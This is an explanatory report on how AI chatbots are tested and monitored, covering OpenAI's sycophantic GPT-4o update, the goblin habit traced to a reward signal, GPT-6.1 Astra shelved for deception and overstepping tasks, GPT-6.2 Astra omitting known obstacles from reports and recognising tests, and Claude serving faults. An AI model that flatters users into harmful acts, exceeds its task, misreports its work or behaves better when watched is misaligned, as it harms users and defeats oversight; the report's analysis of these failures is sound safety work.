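# Testing and Monitoring AI Chatbots Used by Hundreds of Millions of People

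## How a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people is released and watched

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok answer messages using a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from enormous amounts of writing to continue a text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Hundreds of millions of people use the largest chatbots for schoolwork, code, medical questions and advice about their private lives. The companies keep changing these products while people are using them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company shipped five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one model, GPT-4o, in about a year. Any change can introduce a fault, and at this scale a fault that affects one conversation in ten thousand reaches many people. Companies look for these faults by testing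 before a release and monitoring after it.

### What produces an answer

At least six components shape a chatbot's answer, although people usually attribute it to "the model" alone. Changing any component can change how the product behaves.

The model weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The system prompt is a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that the company places before every conversation. Staff can edit it without retraining the model, so it is quick to fix but also easy to break, because a careless line is added to every conversation at once.

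The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, tools and settings, such as how much of a long conversation the model receives and whether the model can search the web. Many products also save notes from a user's earlier conversations and add them to new ones, a feature called memory. Two people who type the same question may therefore send the model quite different inputs. OpenAI found some cases in which memory made a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with its user, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

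A fault in the hardware or software that serves a chatbot can also make its answers worse, even when the model's weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company runs Claude on three families of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each with its own optimisations, and splits the models across tens of chips or more because they are too large for one. Routing software picks the servers for each request. A fault in this system may affect only some users' answers, which makes complaints hard to interpret.

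Safety classifiers are smaller models that check messages or responses for prohibited content. If engineers make a classifier stricter, it will probably block more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the chatbot will seem different to users even though the main model hasn't changed.

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) divide such systems somewhat differently, into five layers that run from data preparation to the finished application. They warn that a fault can start in one layer and appear in another. None of the 94 academic and industry sources they reviewed covered the whole system.

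### From training to rollback

OpenAI described its release process in May 2025, just after it had launched and withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The update's test results had generally looked good, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The details of the release process differ between companies and have surely changed since then, but the order of the stages is typical.

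A change to the model's weights begins in training. OpenAI takes a base model, trains it further on examples of good responses, and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training scores give no information about qualities that no signal measures. How heavily each signal counts matters as much as which signals are used. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into a single update, so they see the combined effect only in later stages.

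The next step is offline evaluation, in which engineers test the chatbot on a fixed set of prompts before release, without real users. OpenAI has such sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, along with safety sets on topics like suicide and health. Engineers can put the old and new versions through identical prompts, but they can only catch problems that somebody has thought to test for. In spring 2025, the OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while the company used its measures of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception mainly to track progress.

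Experts also test the model by hand, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Experienced staff talk with the new version at length and judge how it feels. They can notice an odd tone that no score measures, but they are unlikely to see a rare failure. If ten testers hold 200 conversations each, they have about an 18% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 at least once.

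In red-teaming, people or software attack the product to try to make it misbehave. OpenAI reserves it for its most capable models and for risky new product features, so an ordinary update may not be red-teamed. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will run into that failure, because attackers choose unusual prompts on purpose.

The A/B test is the first stage with production traffic, the real conversations that users have with a released product. The company gives the new version to a random share of users and compares their reactions with those of the rest. Because the assignment is random, if the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the new version is the cause. But the comparison covers only what the company records, which at OpenAI means thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two responses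 shown side by side, and patterns of use. A user who believes a fluent falsehood has no reason to click thumbs-down, and one who enjoys flattery may click thumbs-up. A two-week test will also miss harm that takes two months to develop.

If the results look good, the company usually releases the change to a small share of users first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's engineers call the first recipients "canary" groups. This gradual rollout works much like an A/B test, but its purpose is to limit the damage from a fault that nobody has found yet. On a product with one billion messages a day, a 1% rollout carries 10 million of them, and a failure that affects 3 in 10,000 messages would occur about 3,000 times on the first day. That is ample evidence, but only if somebody is looking for that failure.

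Monitoring continues after release. For ordinary software, this largely means tracking speed, availability and error counts. Naveed and colleagues point out that a system built on a learned model can do well on all of these while its answers get worse. They call this a silent failure because it produces no software error. A chatbot could give dangerous medical advice in half a second, in perfect grammar, and an engineer's dashboard would show no problem. Companies therefore also need evidence such as complaints, feedback clicks and automated checks on samples of conversations. Privacy rules restrict some of this evidence. Anthropic's internal controls limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, and the company acknowledges that this made faults harder to reproduce.

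There is little evidence on how well monitoring works. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and only nine evaluate monitoring on a live product. Most of the material on generative AI, the category that includes chatbots, comes from outside the academic literature, and much of it is vendors' claims about their own tools.

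The last resort is rollback, which returns users to the previous version. This takes time at such a scale, and OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw its GPT-4o update in April 2025, after editing the system prompt the night before as a stopgap. Engineers also need to know which change caused the trouble, which is hard when several have gone out within days of each other. Rollback can't help people who have already acted on a bad answer.

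### Why ordinary software tests fit poorly

A conventional software test pairs an input with an expected output. For example, a tax calculator should return a specific sum for a given income, and if it returns the wrong sum, it will normally return the same wrong sum the next time. Programmers collect these tests into a regression suite and rerun it after every change to check that nothing has broken.

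Neither half of this arrangement works for chatbots. First, their output varies. As Anthropic explains, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities, leaving out the very unlikely words. One different word early on can change the rest of the response. So a prompt has a failure rate, whereas the tax calculator simply passed or failed. If a prompt draws a harmful response 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that 20 runs will produce no harmful response, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Detecting a change takes even more runs, roughly a thousand of each version to reliably tell a 5% failure rate from an 8% one. Engineers can remove the randomness by making the software always take the most probable word, but then they are testing a setting that most users do not have.

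Testing is also difficult because a prompt has no single correct response. Thousands of different responses to "my chest hurts" would be acceptable, so testers can't just compare the chatbot's response with a reference answer. Human reviewers can judge each response, but they are slow and expensive. Companies therefore use a grader, a model that is given a conversation and a rule and judges whether the chatbot's response breaks the rule. For example, the rule might be that the chatbot must not advise anyone to stop a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor.

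Graders make it practical to score hundreds of thousands of responses, before or after release. They sometimes pass bad responses and fail good ones, and the only way to learn how often is to have people judge a sample and compare the results, usually by calculating precision and recall. A grader that resembles the model under test may miss the errors that model tends to make. Graders also won't flag a kind of harm that nobody has written a rule for.

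### How many people, how many messages

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese newsflash citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT still had more than 1.2 billion weekly users on 3 December 2026, with more than 100 million paying. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced on 28 October that Google's main chatbot, the Gemini app, had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, treats this as a monthly figure. It is therefore not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly figure, because someone who opens an app once a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals.

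The number of users may also differ from the number of people. According to a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 usage study, highlighted in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the company counted logged-in users by account and logged-out visitors by browser cookie, so someone with two accounts could count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI used the same method for the 2026 figure.

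The number of messages matters more than the number of users for estimating failures. People on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. The user base has grown by more than half since then, so the daily total is probably much higher now.

### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a company runs $n$ independent tests and finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the more surprising the clean result. Taking 5% as the point where it becomes too surprising to accept, we can solve for the largest rate still compatible with the tests:

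$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ tests with no failures, the company can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Even 10,000 tests without a failure still allow a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At an assumed one billion messages a day, that is 300,000 failures daily, and at ChatGPT's volume of June 2025 it is nearly 790,000. These are upper limits. The true number might be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 300,000. To lower the limit to 1,000 failures a day on a billion messages, the company would need to show a rate below one in a million, which takes three million tests without a failure. Automated tests with a grader might reach that number, but expert testers will not.

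The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the ceiling doubles to $6/n$, or 600,000 failures a day in the same example.

A more serious assumption is that the tests resemble real use. The rule of three works only if the tests are drawn at random from the same mix of conversations that users will have, and a set of prompts written by engineers is not such a sample. Suppose 1% of messages come from very long conversations, the model fails on all of those messages, and the test set contains only short conversations. Every test will pass, however many there are, and the product will fail ten million times a day. Adding near-copies of existing prompts doesn't help either. Ten thousand prompts made from 100 templates may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the ceiling on the failure rate is 3%.

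The gaps can be much larger than 1%. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so an English-only test set leaves out the main language of most users. In the same analysis, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, and tried twice as many kinds of task. A test that asks one question from a fresh account with an empty memory is a poor imitation of someone who has used the product daily for months, though it represents new users fairly well.

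The way people use a chatbot also changes over time. In May 2025 OpenAI observed that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. By then, a test set that matched the traffic of early 2024 would have contained too few such conversations, however large it was.

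## ChatGPT updates that passed testing and still misbehaved

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. From late 2025 several OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's tests missed both faults, and in both cases training had unintentionally rewarded something. After the flattery incident OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and in September 2026 it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason.

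### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025, so an update to it changed the product for everyone who had not chosen another model. OpenAI began releasing a new version on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised people excessively, and OpenAI acknowledges that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Such responses could be dangerous for someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine.

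Complaints began immediately, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the update was a failure. Late that night its engineers edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April they began rolling the update back. Users therefore had the update without the prompt edit for more than two days after the rollout finished, and some still had the edited version until Tuesday.

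The rollout took only about a day, so everyone had the new version by the time OpenAI recognised the fault. If the company had kept the update at 1% of users through the weekend, far fewer people would have received it, but a hundredth of the complaints might have been too few to notice.

### How thumbs-up data weakened the restraint on flattery

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

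The change that drew the most attention was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It was reasonable to try, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

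A toy example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Reinforcement learning needs one score per response, so suppose that engineers take a weighted average of two signals. A user asks about a bad business plan. A frank response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering response scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the two totals are

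$$\text{frank} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w.$$

The flattering response gets the higher total only when $w$ is above 0.375. At a weight of 0.25, the frank response still scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, so an engineer who tested this change alone would see nothing wrong.

Now suppose that another change in the same update raises the primary signal's score for the flattering response from 0.5 to 0.65. Without the thumbs signal, this change is harmless too, because the frank response still scores higher, at 0.80. But with both changes, the flattering response scores 0.7125 and the frank one 0.70. The margin is tiny, but training repeats the comparison over a huge number of responses and pushes the model towards the higher-scoring response each time. An engineer could have approved each change separately and still released a model that flatters users.

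Employees gave a matching account in Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying the teams that examined the update found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would directly test whether the flattery disappears. OpenAI reports no such experiment in its post, so it is hard to say how much of the fault came from the thumbs data and how much from the other changes.

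### What the review picked up

The offline evaluations looked good partly because none of them specifically tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The missing sycophancy test would not have been especially hard to build. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In a simple version, testers ask a model the same question several times, changing only the opinion that the user expresses, and check whether the answer follows the opinion. A few hundred well-chosen prompts, rather than millions, would probably have been enough to detect the problem, since users ran into it within hours.

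The A/B test also looked good, but it was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions, then given some users the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

The new reward signal had trained the model to win users' approval, and the A/B test then measured that same approval, so a model that learned to flatter would do well on both. Choosing the most popular of several candidates makes this worse, because if they differ in how much they flatter, the most flattering one is likely to win. An A/B test is a good way to find out what users like, but here the company needed to know whether what they liked was good for them.

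Users in the test liked HH, but the public complained about it, possibly because people enjoy flattery in a single response and find it irritating by the twentieth. It may also be that most users did like HH. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and an average can rise even if a minority finds the new version unbearable or is harmed by it.

The only remaining sign of a problem was the hands-on testers' unease. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold an update that had tested well and that users liked because of what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call". The testers had no score to set against the A/B result because nobody had built a test that would produce one.

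### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the Times agree on the main events but disagree about how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the Times that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

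Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal test results. But OpenAI describes experts with a vague unease that was easy to misread, while the employees say experts correctly identified the fault before launch and were overruled because of usage figures. The Times relied partly on anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to defend their own team, and OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing mistake to its customers. The employees' version is probably closer to what happened, because it is more specific and a Slack channel on the subject is unlikely to have been invented.

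OpenAI and the Times also describe the rollback differently. OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version with "more balanced responses". The Times identifies that version as GG, a late-March update, and reports that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. But GG had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains by going back further.

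Earlier signs had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received a stream of strange emails from delighted users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. At the time, the company's investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress, so users were the first to notice.

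### The goblin habit of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI traced a later fault much more thoroughly, perhaps because its staff could measure it by counting a word. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.1 onward, put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors without any drop in test scores or jump in training measurements.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the search. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. These percentages don't show how common the words were. If a word appears in one response in 10,000, a 175% rise takes it to fewer than three in 10,000. OpenAI saw no particular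 cause for alarm at the time.

The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI's analysts compared different groups of users. ChatGPT lets people choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy". It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The remaining 97.5% of responses contained only a third of the mentions, so the word was roughly 78 times as frequent per response under the Nerdy personality as elsewhere:

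$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78.$$

This made it unlikely that the models were just repeating an internet trend, which would have affected all the personalities more evenly. The system prompt for the Nerdy personality was another possible cause. It told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness, which might be enough to produce a few mentions of goblins. But the word had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

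OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to go through responses that models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses that contained neither word. The reward signal that stood out was the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, which tended to give the responses with those words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the researchers had compared responses across different tasks, the difference might have come from tasks about fantasy games, where good answers mention goblins.

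The 76.2% figure measures how consistent the preference was but not its size, which may have been quite small. As with flattery, training can turn a small but persistent advantage into a habit.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, yet a third of the uses of "goblin" occurred without it. The researchers therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt. As the rate rose under the Nerdy prompt, it rose by nearly the same proportion without it. We would expect this if the habit was spreading, because all of the personalities share one set of weights, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. The evidence is indirect, since some other part of training could have raised both rates, and OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer.

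### Why GPT-5.5 inherited the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, soon after launching GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins dropped. It also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. But goblins appeared more often in GPT-5.5's responses than they had in GPT-5.4's responses outside the Nerdy personality, even though OpenAI never offered that personality with GPT-5.5.

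This happens because AI companies reuse what their models write. Engineers may take some of a model's responses from reinforcement learning and use them as examples to train a later model, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. If the reward signal favoured mentions of goblins, some of these examples will contain them. A model trained on these examples mentions goblins more often, and its responses may in turn become training data. Once this cycle has started, deleting the original reward signal does not stop it.

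When OpenAI's researchers searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the cleaned data came too late for it.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt that Codex gives the model, and published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the goblins back. The instruction suppressed the goblins in Codex but left the habit in the model's weights. That was good enough for goblins, but it would be much less reassuring if a faulty reward had taught the model something deceptive, such as the calculator hacking that a later section describes.

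Roughly four months passed between the first goblin count in November and the retirement of the personality in March. An early audit of the reward signals might have saved most of that time, but in November the company had little reason to have researchers investigate a harmless word. The investigation gave the company new tools for auditing model behaviour.

### Did OpenAI let behaviour block a launch?

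After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was imperfect or came from testers' impressions, and even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce updates along with their known limitations.

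GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year, so the pressure that had favoured HH in April was still there.

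The launches that followed only partly show that OpenAI kept its promise to consider behaviour seriously. GPT-5.1 came out a month later, and users soon complained that its personality was overfamiliar. It is unclear whether any tester objected beforehand. With GPT-5.5, employees noticed a quirk involving goblins before launch, and OpenAI patched the prompt and went ahead. That was sensible, since the promise did not require stopping a launch for every quirk.

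OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, lists a more formal barrier, an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. Alignment here roughly means that a model does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. OpenAI introduced the evaluation as one of its precautions against GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the same concern had slowed the model's release in August, when the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Because that delay concerned the model's capabilities, it did not test the promise about how models behave.

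*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

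*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for shelving the model. It showed high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. These behaviors are more dangerous together. If a model exceeds its instructions but honestly reports what it did, the user can object and try to undo the damage, but if it also misreports what it did, the user may never find out.

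OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other faults, as grounds for blocking a launch, and in this case it kept its word, at some commercial cost. The timing may have made that easier. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a broader push within the industry at the time to slow increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

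But GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier case than the GPT-4o update. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. OpenAI therefore had measurements that supported caution, whereas in April 2025 all the measurements favoured a launch and only the testers' judgement was against it. The hardest part of the 2025 promise was to block a popular model on the basis of such judgement, and we can learn little from the GPT-6.1 decision about whether OpenAI would do that.

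Jackson approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The GPT-4o episode supports that worry to some extent, because the same company weighed experts' doubts against encouraging usage figures and went with the figures. But an outside regulator with access only to the formal results would have seen good evaluations and a successful A/B test, and would probably have approved the update too. Outside review would have helped only if the reviewers could also have heard from the testers.

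### What came after GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI continued to release models, including Sol and Terra, cheaper members of the GPT-6.1 family. On 17 November, seven weeks after confirming that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the new model's predecessor, so GPT-6.1 Astra was skipped in the series.

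The new model still had the problem to some extent. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety report OpenAI publishes with a major model. On most alignment evaluations GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it reported on its work. For example, a model might say it had finished a program without mentioning that it couldn't get one part to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", apparently OpenAI's name for this kind of omission.

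This fault is milder than the ones Jain described, but it is still a form of deception, and it matters more as users delegate more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for people's hardest projects, where users are least able to check every step. The company evidently judged this fault acceptable, although it had judged GPT-6.1 Astra's unacceptable. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, so it does not show how much GPT-6.2 Astra differs from that model.

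Mowshowitz is not reassured by the similar scores, because he already considered GPT-6 Astra fairly misaligned. He also expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads a steady score as a sign that alignment has got worse. The system card offers some support for this view, since GPT-6.2 Astra seemed to recognise tests more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with users, which makes the same score weaker evidence of alignment than it was for GPT-6 Astra.

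Some outside testers who tried GPT-6.2 early found that it got stuck in unproductive loops, declared tasks complete too soon and gave confusing responses, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that it still had work to do (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). The reply may well be correct, but if engineers were still changing the model shortly before launch, testers had little time with the version that users received.

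### Is it cheaper to roll back quickly?

One could object that so much review isn't worth the time. OpenAI ships many updates, most of which presumably improve the product, and each week of review delays those improvements. Some faults will get through anyway. OpenAI itself concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. It also withdrew the GPT-4o update in less than a week. On this view, a company should release quickly, watch closely and withdraw any update that turns out badly.

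We can make the trade-off a bit more precise. Let $p$ be the chance that an update has a serious fault, $q$ the chance that extra review would find it, $D$ the number of days that users would otherwise be exposed, $H$ the harm per day and $C$ the cost of the review, including the delay. Extra review is then worth it when

$$p \, q \, D \, H > C.$$

The case for rollback depends on $D$ being small. Even then, $H$ can be large on a product of this size. Assuming one billion messages a day, four days of exposure cover four billion messages. If one in 100,000 of them encouraged somebody to do something seriously harmful, that would be 40,000 messages.

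In the GPT-4o case, $D$ was also much larger than it looks. The rollback removed HH after a few days but returned people to GG, which had a milder form of the same fault, and GPT-5 did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August. If a fault has grown over several updates, the last good version may be months old and worse at everything else. Rollback also depends on somebody noticing the fault. HH's was so obvious that people mocked it within hours, but OpenAI did not withdraw its predecessors after the emails about them arrived in March.

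Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was not responsible for all of these cases. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April, so most of his conversations took place before the update existed. We also can't tell from a collection of cases how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. But if sycophancy did contribute, most of the harm probably came from the milder versions that were in use for months, and the quick rollback of HH did nothing to prevent that harm.

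Review would also have added less expense and delay in this case than the objection assumes. OpenAI had already paid its expert testers to examine HH, and they had already found something wrong. Acting on their doubts would have meant holding the update for perhaps a week or two to finish a sycophancy test that was already in development. $C$ was therefore small and $q$ was close to 1.

GPT-5.1's odd use of the word "goblin" is the best argument for relying on monitoring after release instead of longer testing before it. $H$ was close to zero, and it would have been absurd to delay the model for months to search for odd words. Watching production traffic was the right approach to this kind of fault. Rollback was not much of a remedy, though, because the goblins had already entered the training data for the next model.

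The objection is weakest for models that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra covered unauthorised transactions and data loss, and a company cannot reverse either by restoring an earlier model. If GPT-6.1 Astra had deleted a customer's files and reported no problems, OpenAI might have learned about it only after the customer looked for them.

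## Claude's quality losses in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users began to complain that Claude had become less capable. Each time, Anthropic took weeks to trace the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software that runs or surrounds the model. The model's weights had not changed, whereas both of the OpenAI faults were in the weights because training had caused them.

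### How the same weights can give worse answers

A model's weights determine only how likely each possible token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next in a given text. Other software has to supply the right text, do the arithmetic correctly across many chips, pick a token from the resulting probabilities, and repeat these steps until the answer is finished. A fault in any step can spoil the output of a good model. Rare errors also add up because the steps repeat for every token. If the software picks a wrong token once in 1,000 times, about 39% of 500-token answers will contain at least one wrong token.

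Recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and can refer to it on later turns. The harness sets how much reasoning the model should do and how much of its earlier reasoning it is shown. These settings matter most in products like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where Claude may read dozens of files, edit several and run tests before it reports to the user.

Faults like these are silent failures, which can go unnoticed for much longer than an ordinary outage. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), around 10% of requests to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models started failing at 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026. The first public notice came at 17:29, and the incident ended at 19:20. In both of the episodes below, the earliest fault lasted about a month.

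### Three serving faults, August to September 2025

The earliest fault was in routing. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August, its software sent some ordinary short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, and unintentionally caused many more short requests to go to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers.

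The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a user, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. Without stickiness, a 0.8% fault would give about 55% of people who send 100 requests at least one bad answer, and most of them would ignore it. With stickiness, fewer people are affected, but they get a long run of bad answers, and other users don't understand their complaints. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who bought the same model through Amazon's cloud, where it peaked at 0.18% of requests, and on Google's cloud, where it affected less than 0.0004%.

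On 25 August Anthropic introduced a second fault by misconfiguring its servers that use Google's TPUs. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

The third fault took much longer to understand. When Claude picks a token, the software must first find the most probable candidates, which is difficult because the calculation is spread over several chips. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format to save time.

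A simplified example shows how this can lose a token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.6010. The nearest number available in the 16-bit format is 0.6016. If one step records the highest probability as 0.6016, and another step, working in 32 bits, keeps only tokens that reach that value, the most likely token falls 0.0006 short and is discarded. The software then has to choose among less likely tokens. If the model gave "Paris" a 97% probability as the capital of France, the software would have to choose from the tokens that share the other 3%.

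In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for the precision problem. In late August 2025 they replaced it with what they believed was a proper fix. But the workaround had been hiding a different bug, in a fast approximate method of finding the top candidates. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

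Anthropic confirmed this bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September after user reports that matched the bug. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back too. They also switched to the exact method, although it was slightly slower.

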